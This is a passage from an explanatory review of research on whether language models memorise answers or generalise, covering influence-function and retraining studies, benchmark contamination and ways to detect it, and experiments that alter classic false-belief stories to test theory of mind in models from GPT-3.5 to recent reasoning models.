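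In a random subset of the 5 million documents, Ruis and colleagues found answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 two-step sums, in documents that hadn't ranked highly. This is good evidence that the answers to the sums weren't missing from the top 500 simply because they were missing from all the documents. The evidence is weaker for slopes and equations, for which they found only three such steps, although the slope questions also have the formulas and code as positive evidence. The models may also have depended on rare documents outside the sample. The researchers thought this unlikely for such simple mathematics, but they couldn't rule it out. They also left out the later stage of training on example instructions.

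It is also unclear whether influence functions find the right documents. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested this on models small enough to train twice. They removed the sentences that supported a fact, such as those mentioning both Paris and France, and picked out the facts that a model learned only when it had those sentences. They then checked whether influence functions pointed to the removed sentences. On average, the functions ranked these sentences above others, but not by much for facts. At best, 35% of the ten highest-ranked sentences mentioned both halves of the fact, and in a model trained on Wikipedia the best result was 26%. Many of the others mentioned only one half.

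This makes the percentages in the Command R study less certain, because the method may have ranked some documents too low, whether they contributed to factual or mathematical answers. The contrast between the two kinds of question is harder to attribute to such errors, since the method would have to miss answers to mathematical questions far more often than answers to factual ones. It would still be risky to infer from a low rank that a document played no part.

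Retraining gives more direct evidence, and *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used it to study grammar. One example is the choice between "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" and the same sentence ending in "herself". A model that matched the last word to the nearest name would wrongly choose "herself". For each of 15 grammatical patterns, the researchers set aside the sentences their filters identified as examples. From the rest, they removed the 60,000 sentences that most influenced the model's choices, then trained the model again.

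Removing the training sentences that mattered most for a grammatical pattern lowered accuracy on that pattern in every case, by a median of about 12 percentage points more than removing 60,000 random sentences of similar length and vocabulary. Removing sentences that shared many words with the test did less damage, and removing those that mattered most for a different pattern typically lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points. The influential sentences tended to share part of the pattern's structure. The models seem to have learned each pattern partly from sentences that don't contain it, which wouldn't be possible if they only stored examples. These models were small, with about 67 million parameters, and some of the largest drops were for patterns they had barely learned.

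### Stored answers and rules in one model

The same model can rely on memory for one task and on more general methods for another. In *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024) examined the Pythia models, whose training text is public. They counted how often phrases from a question and its answer appear together in that text, and compared the counts with the probabilities the models gave to the answers. The counts and probabilities matched most closely for trivia questions and hardly at all for translation. Larger models did better at every task, but the match became closer only for trivia. This evidence is indirect, because a model that had learned a general method might also do better on topics that appeared more often in its training text.

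In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) split the weights of OLMo-2 7B into components and estimated how much each one matters for predictions averaged over a large sample of text. A component that supports a widely used ability should affect this average more than one that mainly helps the model recite a particular passage. When the researchers removed the components with the least effect, the model recited far fewer memorised passages. It also got worse at recalling facts and at arithmetic. But it could still find a fact in a passage supplied with the question, and its logical reasoning held up and sometimes improved.

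Arithmetic suffered along with recitation, even though the Command R models seemed to learn their mathematics from general instructions. These findings are compatible if a model can combine general and narrower methods in a single answer. A person doing long multiplication follows a general procedure but recalls 7 × 8 from memory. A language model might similarly have a general method for ordering the steps of (7 − 4) × 7 but rely on narrower mechanisms for each step.

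An experiment on a newer model shows how arbitrary some of the stored associations are. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, found that 83% of the computer-generated worked solutions in one part of Olmo-3-7B's training text began with "Okay". They replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a sample of that text and repeated this stage of training. When they made the model start its answers to a set of mathematics problems with "Chicken", it got 37.2% right, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the unedited text and given the same opening word. "Chicken" has nothing to do with mathematics, so the model's habit of working through a problem after that word came entirely from the association in its training text. The experiment doesn't show whether the working itself was general, because the researchers changed only the cue.

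Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, recommend asking which mechanisms a given model uses for a given task, and conclude that it is a mistake to ask whether language models as a class memorise or understand. Even a single task, such as tracking beliefs, may be too broad a category. A model that has memorised the answer to the story of Sally's marble could still work out from the facts which door code a bookkeeper will try after a holiday, or it could get that second problem wrong. The experiments on addition, grammar and slopes make it plausible that training could produce a general procedure for tracking beliefs, but none of them tested whether it has.

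## Could the answers have been in the training data?

A language model is large enough to store a short published test, so if the test was in its training text, its answers may come from memory. Training text is contaminated if it includes test items, close variants of them or their answers. Contamination can give a model a high score even if the model has no procedure for working out what people believe, and it can happen without anybody cheating.

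### From the exact question to ordinary fiction

Suppose a researcher writes a test question about the bookkeeper who comes back from holiday after her firm has changed the door code. Many things in a model's training text could help it answer, some far more than others.

| In the training text | Example | Can the test's author exclude it? |
|---|---|---|
| The item and its answer | The bookkeeper story, followed by "the old code" | Yes, by keeping the item private or writing it after the model's training ended |
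| The item alone | The same story and question with no answer | Yes, in the same way |
| A paraphrase | A cashier comes back from sick leave after the shop has changed the till password | Only if somebody copied it from the item; other people can write similar stories independently |
| Papers about the test | An article explaining why the bookkeeper is wrong, and why she would be right if a colleague had texted her | Only while the test is unpublished |
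| The story type | Many stories in which something changes while somebody is away | No |
| Ordinary fiction | Romeo finds Juliet drugged and believes that she is dead | No |

A model can answer a test question from memory if its training data included both the question and the answer. If the data included only the question, the wording is familiar but the model still has to work out the answer. A paraphrase of a question can be almost as useful as the original. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, cite a 2023 experiment in which training on reworded test questions raised a 13-billion-parameter model to the level of GPT-4.

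Angulo and colleagues classify contamination by which remedies fail against it. They conclude that a private test protects only against copies of the items, including reworded ones. It doesn't help if the model has seen hundreds of other stories with the same structure. It is also hard to keep a test private, because anyone who runs it on a company's servers sends the company the questions. A model that can search the web during the test may find a published answer even if its training text never contained one.

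Papers about a test often print altered questions meant to rule out memorised answers, and those questions can then end up in training data themselves. Ullman's 2023 paper, for example, contains altered false-belief stories and explains the right answers, so both may be in the training data of a model trained after 2023.

Ordinary fiction is at the far end of the scale and probably should not count as contamination. Angulo and colleagues argue that earlier exposure becomes contamination only when it lets a system reach its score without the ability the test is meant to measure. A model would have acquired that ability if it learned from thousands of scenes like Romeo's that people act on what they believe, but it would have acquired only a template if all it learned was that absent characters are usually wrong.

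### What contamination does to a score

Suppose 60% of a test's items are contaminated. A model gets 95% of those right and 55% of the rest. Its reported score is

0.60 × 95% + 0.40 × 55% = 57% + 22% = 79%

If the model would have got 55% of the items right without contamination, its score of 79% is 24 points too high. On a question with two possible locations, 55% is barely better than guessing, whereas 79% suggests a real but imperfect ability. The score alone doesn't show whether contamination raised it, because an uncontaminated model could also get 79% of such items right.

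More generally, the inflation is *c*(*a* − *b*), where *c* is the share of contaminated items, *a* is the model's accuracy on them and *b* is the accuracy it would have had on them without the exposure. Researchers rarely know *b*, and substituting the accuracy on the clean items can mislead them because the best-known items may also be the easiest. If the model would have got 70% of the contaminated items right anyway, the inflation is 0.60 × (95 − 70), or 15 points.

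Training on some of a test's items may also raise a model's scores on the others, even if those others were not in the training data. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They took 250 reasoning problems from MuSR, in which the facts are embedded in stories, and split them in half. They trained Olmo 3 7B, an open model from 2025, on new versions of one half that kept each problem's logical structure. Accuracy on the other half rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, about the same as on the half that had been rewritten. Accuracy on a separate set of detective puzzles stayed at roughly 28%.

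Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation, meaning that the gain extends to unseen items from the same test but not to related tests. The evidence for the second part is fairly weak. Guessing would give about 24% on the detective puzzles, so they may have been too hard for the model, and in a similar experiment with programming problems the gain did extend to another test. The training examples also included worked solutions from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, so part of the gain may have come from learning a good way to approach such problems.

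In a more realistic version, the researchers mixed four variants of each problem from one half into 10,000 ordinary training examples. Olmo 3, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3.5 9B then scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen half than the same models trained without the variants. Part of the gap for Olmo 3 arose because the model trained without the variants got worse. But if effects of this size are common, the 55% in the example above is also too high, and comparing contaminated with clean items will underestimate how much contamination inflates scores.

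### Searching the training text

The most direct way to detect contamination is to search the training text for the test questions. Companies usually look for long runs of identical text. OpenAI looked for shared runs of 13 words when it checked GPT-3 and 50 characters when it checked GPT-4. This catches copies, but it misses the same problem with new details, such as a version of Sally's story in which Amina's keys move from a drawer to a coat pocket.

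Spiesberger and colleagues searched the published training data of Olmo 3 to find out how much such filters miss. Their search covered a 1% sample of the initial training text and all the data from later stages. They converted passages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, found the passages closest to each test item, and had another language model judge whether each passage posed the same problem as the item. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one such duplicate, as did 76% of the problems they took from CodeForces, a programming competition site. No single standard filter would have removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. All the filters together would have removed 11% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates.

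The researchers also found word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in one of Olmo 3's later training sets. The Olmo team had filtered its data and reported scores on ZebraLogic, and has since fixed the error. But the researchers found no duplicates of the MuSR problems, so we can't assume theory-of-mind tests are as contaminated as programming exercises, which thousands of tutorials repeat.

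Few companies publish their training text, so outsiders sometimes search the web for test questions instead. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) did this for 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. They flagged a question if the top five results contained the right answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences, which was true of 13.8% of the questions. This is a rough guide to exposure, because a model's training text may have lacked pages that are online now and included pages that have since disappeared.

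The audit also estimates that contamination adds about 4 points to accuracy on MMLU. Reddy M and Karmakar calculated this by multiplying the share of flagged questions by the models' reported accuracy and then by a fixed 0.4. In terms of *c*(*a* − *b*), they measured *c* but assumed that exposure raises accuracy on the flagged questions by about 30 points.

### Asking the model for the missing text

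Researchers can also give the model the first sentence of a test item and ask for the next one exactly as published, or name the test and ask for an example from it. If the model reproduces a long and unusual passage word for word, that passage was almost certainly in its training data.

Several groups have run these checks on theory-of-mind tests. *XToM* (2025) reports results for GPT-4o (2024) and DeepSeek-R1 (2025) on three tests that were translated into other languages for the paper. These are ToMi, a 2019 collection of Sally-Anne-style stories; FANToM, which uses conversations; and NegotiationToM, which uses negotiations over camping supplies. In *MuSeToM*, Chan, Chung and colleagues (2026) checked BigToM and OpenToM, two story collections they had used to build a new test about when a character should change a belief. They ran 100 trials for each combination of collection, model and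 method, and compared the output with the originals automatically and then by hand.

| Test | Model | Matches when asked for an example | Matches when given the first sentence | Check by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi, in English | GPT-4o | 36 of 100 | 12 of 100 | *XToM* |
| ToMi, in English | DeepSeek-R1 | 30 of 100 | 10 of 100 | *XToM* |
| FANToM and NegotiationToM | GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 0 | *XToM* |
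| BigToM and OpenToM | All models checked | 0 | 0 | Chan and colleagues |

The ToMi matches are hard to interpret. A program generated the ToMi stories in language that the survey *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) describes as simplified, so a model that has learned the pattern could produce a matching line without having stored the story. *XToM* counts matches to story patterns as well as to actual items. GPT-4o also completed 10 of 100 stories in Chinese and 8 in Japanese. The translations were made for *XToM*, so GPT-4o is unlikely to have memorised them. It may have been translating a memorised English story or filling in a familiar pattern. Either way, a high score on ToMi is poor evidence of general inference.

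The zeros for BigToM and OpenToM are some evidence against word-for-word copying, but they don't rule it out. If a model could recite 3% of OpenToM's 7,000 stories, a random sample of 100 would still miss all of those about one time in twenty. A bigger problem is that a model could have seen a story in training and learned its answer without being able to recite it, just as many people can retell a joke correctly without remembering the exact wording.

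Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, measured how much a completion check misses. They tested 11 open models released between 2021 and 2024 whose training data is known. They gave each model 50 tokens of a document and recorded how much of the next 50 it reproduced. The check scored 0.73 at distinguishing collections the models had trained on from collections they hadn't, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It worked best on repetitive text such as computer code. Lau and colleagues think it is too strict for ordinary prose that appeared only once in the training data.

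In a related method, the model sees a multiple-choice question, the right answer and all but one of the wrong answers, and has to supply the missing wrong answer. Someone who knows the subject can find the right answer without having seen the exam, but has no obvious way to know which wrong answers the examiners made up.

Reddy M and Karmakar tried this on the same 513 MMLU questions with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-235B. On average, the models restored the hidden answer exactly 14.2% of the time and produced at least half of its words 45.8% of the time. A second version hid one long word from the question, and the models restored it 47.4% of the time. The audit counted a question as memorised if a model passed either version, which gives its headline figure of 72.5%.

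That figure is probably much too high. The audit compares the word results with a chance rate of almost zero, which is right only for someone picking words at random from the dictionary. Most readers could fill the gap in "Sally will look for her marble in the ______ where she left it" with a container, and many gaps are easier. Wrong answers can be predictable too. If three of the options are north, south and east, a reader can supply west without having seen the exam. The 14.2% of exact matches is better evidence of memorisation, though it must include some lucky or easy guesses.

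The result for DeepSeek-R1 is also suspicious. It never restored a hidden word exactly in 513 attempts, while each of the other five models did so at least half the time. It also answered only 29% of a separate set of 100 questions correctly, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Reddy M and Karmakar suggest that the model had memorised the exam's concepts without the wording, but a fault in how the experiment collected the model's answers seems more likely.

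For those 100 questions, they also had GPT-4o write versions that described the subject indirectly instead of naming it. Average accuracy across the six models fell from 61.5% to 54.5%. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-235B each lost 14.6 points, whereas GPT-4o's accuracy barely changed. Reliance on familiar wording could explain the drop, but the models also had to work out what the indirect descriptions referred to, and GPT-4o may have had an advantage on questions it had written itself. The size of the effect is also unclear, because the paper's breakdown by subject gives an average drop of 11.5 points for the same questions, not 7.

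Hiding an answer option to test for memorisation would be nearly useless for false-belief tasks, because a model could find the missing option in the story. When the question is where Sally will look, for example, the wrong answer is the box, which the story mentions.

### Reading the token probabilities

A model can retain traces of a text that it can't reproduce, and these may show in the probabilities it gives to each token. It should give higher probabilities to the tokens in a passage from its training data than to those in a similar passage that it wasn't trained on. Researchers call tests based on this idea membership tests. The simplest uses the average penalty over the whole passage. Another, called Min-K%, uses only the least likely tokens, on the theory that only a passage missing from the training data will contain a few words that the model finds very unlikely.

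But some text is easy to predict whether or not the model has seen it, such as a story that begins with Sally putting her marble in a basket. In the comparison by Lau and colleagues, the average penalty scored 0.59 and Min-K% scored 0.60, little better than chance. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) adds that Min-K% becomes less reliable when the training text contains a paraphrase instead of the original.

One way to check is to compare the suspect test with similar items that the model can't have been trained on. If the model consistently assigns higher probability to the suspect items, it has probably trained on them. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested this method and two others on 25 models. The comparison gave 28 right verdicts out of 32 when the unseen items came from the same source as the suspect ones. It gave wrong verdicts when the two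 sets differed in other ways, because those differences were misread as signs of training. Across all three methods, 201 of 335 verdicts (60%) were right.

Those favourable conditions are hard to arrange for theory-of-mind tests. Zarzecki and colleagues used at least a thousand texts on each side for the final comparison, but BigToM has only 200 basic stories. For a classic such as the Sally-Anne story, somebody would also have to write the unseen items from scratch and make them as predictable as the originals, without knowing how predictable the originals would have been to a model that had never seen them.

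A newer kind of test checks whether showing a model a few texts from a collection improves its predictions of the others. If the model wasn't trained on the collection, the examples should help, because it picks up their style and vocabulary. If it has memorised the collection, they add little and may even interfere. Lau and colleagues turned this into a method that needs only the words a model outputs, not their probabilities, and it scored 0.95. But the unseen collections in their experiment were all newer than the models, so differences in date or subject may have contributed to the score. When Zarzecki and colleagues tried a related method on matched collections, it gave equally high scores to the parts that the models had trained on and the parts they hadn't. The method seems to detect familiarity with a type of text, which would be useful for finding out whether a model is familiar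 with a type of story, but it can't show that the model was trained on a particular test.

Companies also train their models further after the initial stage. According to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), training on human ratings can erase the traces that membership tests rely on. Lau and colleagues found that the traces their method uses mostly survived later training, so the problem may depend on the method.

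Order tests avoid the need for a matched set of unseen items. Researchers usually publish a test as a file with its items in a particular order, which is often arbitrary. A model that wasn't trained on the file should be no more likely to assign the highest probability to that order than to any other. Suppose a researcher measures the probability that a model gives to the whole file, then shuffles the items 99 times and measures each version. If the published order is the most probable of the 100, the chance of that happening by luck is 1 in 100. Differences in difficulty or style can't explain such a result, so it is strong evidence that the model was trained on the file. But the test works only if the model was trained on the file as a whole. It would not detect that a model had learned the stories from scattered blog posts and textbooks, even if the model had memorised the answers.

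Before publishing a test, its author can add a marker string, a long random sequence of characters, to every file. If a model can later reproduce the string, its training text contained it. Companies can also search for the string and discard the files that contain it. But people who copy a story from the test onto a web page rarely copy the string with it, and a company's software might remove the string but keep the stories. A model could also learn the string from a page that only discusses it. The psychology papers of the 1980s have no marker strings, so the method can't help with the classic tasks.

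### What a negative check leaves open

*When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) distinguishes two ways an audit can fail. The comparison may be bad, or the sample may be too small to reveal contamination that exists. In either case the audit may find no contamination, and a reader could easily take that to mean the test is clean.

Completion checks, order tests and marker strings all detect traces of a particular text, so a model that had trained on a hundred reworded Sally-Anne stories could pass every one of them. So could a model that had never seen any version of the test but had learned the story type thoroughly. This matters particularly for BigToM because a language model wrote its stories, which are therefore likely to follow patterns that language models have learned well, even if no model can recite them. Chan and colleagues found no matches when they checked 100 of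 the source dialogues for *NegotiationToM* (2024) with ChatGPT and GPT-4, but they acknowledge that they can't rule contamination out. They say that the only systematic solution is for companies to publish all their training data.

Most companies don't release their training data. Trott and colleagues argue that this makes contamination virtually impossible to detect in closed models. Lau and colleagues note that companies that sell access to their strongest models also reveal few or no token probabilities. This rules out most membership tests and the order test. Outsiders can still look for indirect evidence by checking whether a model recites a test, whether its accuracy falls when somebody changes a familiar story, and whether it does as well on freshly written problems.

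Companies could at least say what they know about contamination. Angulo and colleagues had two people examine 41 documents that report test results, 21 released by seven organisations and 20 research papers. None addressed all five types of contamination that Angulo and colleagues distinguish. Spiesberger and colleagues point out that developers are also at a disadvantage if they are open about their data. Olmo 3 now has a documented contamination problem because its developers let other people search its data, while a closed model with a worse problem would look cleaner.

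### How different does a new item have to be?

In *Deflating Deflationism*, a philosophical paper on whether language models have minds, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) describe freshly written questions as the gold standard for ruling out contamination. But if a new story only replaces Sally and Anne with Amina and Luis, a model could answer it from memory even though no filter would find the story in the training text. Grzankowski and colleagues think one could reasonably call this contamination. A story about a substantially different situation would be better evidence, but they admit that it is unclear how different it has to be.

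Spiesberger and colleagues say that a training problem duplicates a test problem if learning to solve the training problem is enough to solve the test problem. This definition works fairly well for programming exercises, where two problems can call for the same algorithm. It works less well for problems about beliefs, because what a model learns from a story depends on the model. The story about Sally's marble is enough to solve the problem about the bookkeeper's door code if the model learns from it that people act on the last thing they knew, but it doesn't help if the model learns only that the marble goes with "basket". Applying the definition to what a model actually learns can't be right, because more of the training text would then count as contamination the better the model generalises.

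Angulo and colleagues recommend reporting scores on original and changed items side by side instead of setting a threshold. They suggest choosing in advance some changes that shouldn't affect the ability being tested, such as new names or an irrelevant extra sentence. A drop in score too large to be due to chance is evidence that the model relied on the familiar pattern. The method is practical, but a model could do equally well on all the changed items and still depend on a pattern the researchers didn't change.

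How novel a test story needs to be should probably depend on the claim. New wording rules out only reliance on the exact text. Ruling out reliance on the moved-object template takes a story with no moved object, such as one about a patient who takes the wrong pill because a pharmacist mislabelled the bottle. A claim of general inference needs many situations that differ from each other and from the published tests, so that no single template covers them. It can't require stories unlike anything in the training text, because people don't meet that standard either. Any adult who takes a false-belief test has heard many stories about people who were mistaken, and as Grzankowski and colleagues point out, earlier exposure also affects how well people do on psychological tests.

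## What happens when a familiar test story is changed?

Outsiders can rarely search a model's training text, but they can change a familiar story and see whether the model's answer changes with it. The most revealing changes reverse the right answer.

### Forty new stories

Kosinski (2023) started the main dispute by suggesting, in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, that theory of mind might have emerged in language models as a by-product of their improving language skills. A research assistant who didn't know this hypothesis wrote 40 new stories in August 2021. The training data came from before September 2021, so the models are unlikely to have stored answers to these exact stories.

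Half of the stories were about moved objects, like the one about John and the cat, and half were about mislabelled containers. In one of the container stories, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She reads the label but doesn't look inside, so she should think the bag contains chocolate.

In the first version of the paper, every story involved a false belief. Kosinski later added three control versions of each story, in which the character's belief is true. Sam looks inside the bag, or the label is correct, or a cousin phones to tell her the bag contains popcorn. He then swapped the popcorn and the chocolate in all four versions, which made eight. For each version, the model had to complete one sentence about what was in the bag and another about what Sam would tell a friend. It solved the task only if it got all 16 sentences right.

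GPT-4 (June 2023) solved 75% of the 40 tasks. GPT-3.5 (November 2022) and its successor GPT-3.5 Turbo (March 2023) each solved 20%. Kosinski compared these scores with Wellman and colleagues' pooled results for children and concluded that GPT-4 matched six-year-olds.

The comparison is loose, because psychologists rarely apply such a strict rule to children. Someone who guessed between two answers for each sentence would solve a task about once in 65,000 attempts. If a model's errors were independent, it would need to get about 98% of the sentences right to solve 75% of the tasks, and about 90% right to solve 20%.

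But GPT-3.5's score fell much further than GPT-4's. GPT-3.5 solved 90% of the tasks in their original form, 60% after Kosinski revised the stories, and 20% once it also had to pass the controls. GPT-4's score fell from 95% to 75%. Much of GPT-3.5's apparent success therefore depended on the lack of controls, but most of GPT-4's did not.

Kosinski also gave GPT-4 the popcorn story one sentence at a time. At first it predicted that Sam would tell her friend about popcorn. Its prediction began to shift towards chocolate when the story mentioned the false label, and it predicted chocolate with certainty once the story said that Sam doesn't look inside. Its answer depended on particular facts in the story.

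Kosinski accepted that memory and superficial patterns probably explain some of the answers. But he argued that a model would need something like theory of mind to adapt a remembered answer to the controls and the reversed versions. That claim seems too strong, since a story template could include conditions such as whether the character looked inside or got a phone call. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) credit Kosinski with excluding simple shortcuts, but they want researchers to test, as animal behaviour researchers do, whether learned associations could produce the same answers.

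### Ullman's eight alterations

Ullman was responding to the first version of Kosinski's paper, which had no controls. He took two stories that GPT-3.5 had got right, the popcorn story and the cat story, and changed each in four ways. Anyone who keeps track of what each character has seen or heard can easily follow the changes.

| What Ullman changed | What the character should think | What GPT-3.5 predicted |
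|---|---|---|
| The bag is made of transparent plastic | Popcorn | Chocolate (95%) |
| Sam can't read | She has no reason to think it is chocolate | Chocolate (98%) |
| A friend, whom Sam believes, has told her that the bag has popcorn in it and to ignore the label | Popcorn | Chocolate (97%) |
| Sam filled the bag with popcorn and wrote the label herself | Popcorn | Chocolate (87%) |
| Mark moves the cat from a glass chest to a transparent plastic box | In the box | In the chest (94%) |
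| The cat is *on* the basket and then *on* the box, and John looks around the room | On the box | On the basket (97%) |
| Mark phones John to say he is going to move the cat to the box, and John believes him | In the box | In the basket (97%) |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat himself | In the box | In the basket (99%) |

The last result is the most damaging, because the story's events hardly change. Mark put the cat in the box, so he should think it is there. Ullman suggests that a model trained on many stories like Sally's might have learned that people look for an object where it isn't, whichever person the question is about.

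GPT-3.5's answers also depended on how Ullman phrased the question. When he asked where Mark would *look* for the cat, the model put 54% on the basket and 43% on the box. In the story with the transparent bag, he also gave it a sentence saying that Sam is delighted to have found the bag and loves eating what is in it. The model correctly favoured popcorn, by 58% to 36%. An earlier version of his paper had reported chocolate for that sentence too, which Ullman traced to an extra space he had typed before "Sam finds the bag". Since an extra space could reverse the answer, the model probably had no stable estimate of what Sam believed.

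The stories are flawed, though, because all four alterations of the cat story keep a sentence saying that the returning character doesn't know what happened in the room while he was away. In the version with the phone call, John does know, or at least has good reason to think he does, and the leftover sentence may have made the model more likely to answer "the basket".

Kosinski objected that Ullman had altered only two of the 40 stories, and that a few failures don't show how often a model fails. He also suggested that GPT-3.5 might not have understood what "transparent" means. How common such failures are is a separate question from whether one shows that the ability is missing.

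### The alterations on a larger scale

*Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (Shapira, Levy and colleagues, 2023) applied Ullman's alterations to the rest of Kosinski's stories. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to unintended hints from its owner. GPT-4 (March 2023) got 97.5% on the original moved-object stories and 83.3% on those where somebody tells the character about the move. It got 68.8% when the question was about the person who had moved the object, and 0% when the containers were transparent or the object was on them instead of in them.

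An older OpenAI model, from January 2022, scored 66.7% with transparent containers, 71.4% with the object on top and 93.8% on questions about the other person. GPT-4 did worse on all three, even though newer models did better on the original stories. Guessing between two places would give about 50%, so a score of 0% suggests that GPT-4 was following the familiar pattern rather than guessing. However, it sometimes avoided the choice with a reply such as "both", and each figure is based on at most 20 stories. Shapira and colleagues also put an example from ToMi, the collection of Sally-Anne-style stories, before each question to show the answer format. This may have made GPT-4 more likely to follow the familiar pattern.

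They suggest two reasons why a model might prefer the false belief. People seldom write down what is obvious. A story in which someone comes home and sees the cat where it is would be dull, so training text probably contains few such stories. Companies also train newer models to be helpful, which may lead the models to treat every detail as relevant. A model might then give weight to a label even after being told that Sam can't read.

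A model can fail in these ways and still score highly on standard tests. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, published in 2024, compared models with 1,907 people and found that GPT-4 models did at least as well as people at identifying false beliefs.

Rewriting a story completely can also lower a model's score, even if the new story tests the same thing. *Theory of mind in language, minds, and machines* (van Dijk, 2025) includes a 2023 study in which Max van Duijn, van Dijk and colleagues tested 11 models on three versions of each story: the original, one with new names and objects, and one with an entirely new situation that called for the same kind of inference. For comparison, they also gave the tests to 37 children aged seven and eight.

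Several of the larger models did better than the children at predicting where Sally would look. A harder test required working out what one character thinks another believes. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did better than the children on the original version of that test but scored well below them when the situation was entirely new.

On a scale from 0 to 1, the children averaged 0.45 on the easier test and 0.23 on the harder one, far below what psychologists would expect at that age. They had to read the stories on a screen, type their answers and explain them, so their scores partly reflect how well they read and type. Scoring above them is therefore weak evidence of a general ability, while scoring below them is fairly strong evidence that GPT-4 had trouble with the new situation.

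GPT-4 did better on another test, which asks about longer chains of beliefs, such as what Helen thought Sam believed she knew. Nobody had published this version, so the model couldn't have memorised it. GPT-4 did consistently well and mostly outscored a group of 36 children aged nine and ten, while nearly all the other models did worse than the children.

The larger models also scored almost the same on rewritten versions of the Strange Stories, a 1994 test in which characters lie, joke or say things they don't mean. The researchers suggest that books and internet forums contain many examples of irony and misunderstanding, but few that involve working out what someone in a room can see or reach.

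### Reasoning models and objects in plain view

All of these results are from 2023 or earlier, before companies released reasoning models. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tested three such models from 2025 (GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 mini), along with a version of Claude that can answer with or without reasoning first. Every model correctly predicted where Sally would look in the original story and in two modified versions.

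Ullman's stories had been public for years, so de Haan and colleagues wrote a new one for each of his alterations. In one, Jake puts children's toys in a shoe box and writes "nike shoes" on the label himself. In another, he can't read and comes to a road sign. They asked two questions about each story. A model got full marks for a right answer with a sound explanation, and half marks if it came close or corrected itself when asked why.

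The four models that reasoned before answering earned 91% of the available marks on five of the alterations: the see-through box, the character who can't read, the friend's advice, the label that Jake wrote, and the phone call. Claude earned 100% with reasoning and 70% without it. These scores are a large improvement on GPT-3.5, which failed all five in Ullman's versions. The researchers give no scores for the story about the person who moved the object.

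The reasoning models scored 6% on the other two alterations. In one story, Adu puts a flower in a transparent plastic bag of water and goes to school, and Lin moves it to an aquarium while he is away. In the other, Adu leaves the flower on top of a chest and Lin moves it to the top of a suitcase. Adu then comes back into the room, where the flower is in plain view. The models nearly always answered that he would look for it where he had left it. Only GPT-5 earned any marks, getting half marks on both questions about the aquarium.

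Claude's summary of its reasoning about the suitcase listed every event correctly. Claude then noted that Adu hadn't seen Lin move the flower, called the story a "classic false belief task" and answered that he would look on the chest. The summary didn't mention whether he would see the flower when he walked in. It looks very much as though Claude followed a story template, although a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer.

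De Haan and colleagues offer a different explanation. They think these two stories are easy only for someone who can picture the room. People do this without noticing, but a model working from words would need several steps to get from "on the suitcase" to "visible from the door". They add that recognising a classic test couldn't explain why the models had also improved on other kinds of social story. Keller and Eisenmann report a similar view, that a model which has learned about the world only through language has never seen a transparent bag.

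The results for the see-through shoe box story don't fit this explanation well. That story also depends on what a character can see, and the reasoning models earned 94% of the marks on it. But it states that "you can see what is inside", whereas the flower stories leave the reader to infer this. The models may be able to use the fact that an object is visible but fail to infer it themselves. GPT-5 also accepts images, so its knowledge of transparent bags doesn't come only from written descriptions.

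The flower stories may also be less clear than they seem. In Ullman's version with the cat on the box, John looks around the room, but the suitcase story leaves this out and ends by saying that Adu doesn't know what happened. A reader could reasonably imagine Adu walking straight to the chest. De Haan and colleagues gave these stories only to models, so we don't know how many people would choose the chest. Sahin and colleagues point out that adults sometimes fail altered stories too.

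Other evidence suggests that some reasoning models tend to answer as if characters hold false beliefs. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from a 2025 paper by Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues, who used a reworded version of ToMi with both false-belief and true-belief questions. OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini are reasoning models that let the user choose how much reasoning they do before answering.

| Model | False-belief questions | True-belief questions |
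|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024), not a reasoning model | 38.5% | 80.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 (2025) | 77.0% | 59.5% |
| o1 (2024), high effort | 97.0% | 49.0% |
| o3-mini (2025), low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% |
| o3-mini (2025), medium effort | 90.5% | 38.5% |
| o3-mini (2025), high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% |

With more reasoning effort, o3-mini became almost perfect on false beliefs but much worse on true ones. It seems to have become more likely to say that a character was mistaken, whether or not the story supported this. In contrast, o1's true-belief score rose from 37% at low effort to 49% at high effort. GPT-4o missed most of the false beliefs.

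A tendency like this can even produce a score above the human level. In the 2024 comparison with 1,907 people, Meta's LLaMA2 beat the human participants only on the test of recognising when a speaker has unknowingly said something tactless. The researchers then varied how likely it was that the speaker knew, and found that LLaMA2's advantage was illusory. They think the model may have tended to answer that people don't know things.

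### Changes that leave the answer the same

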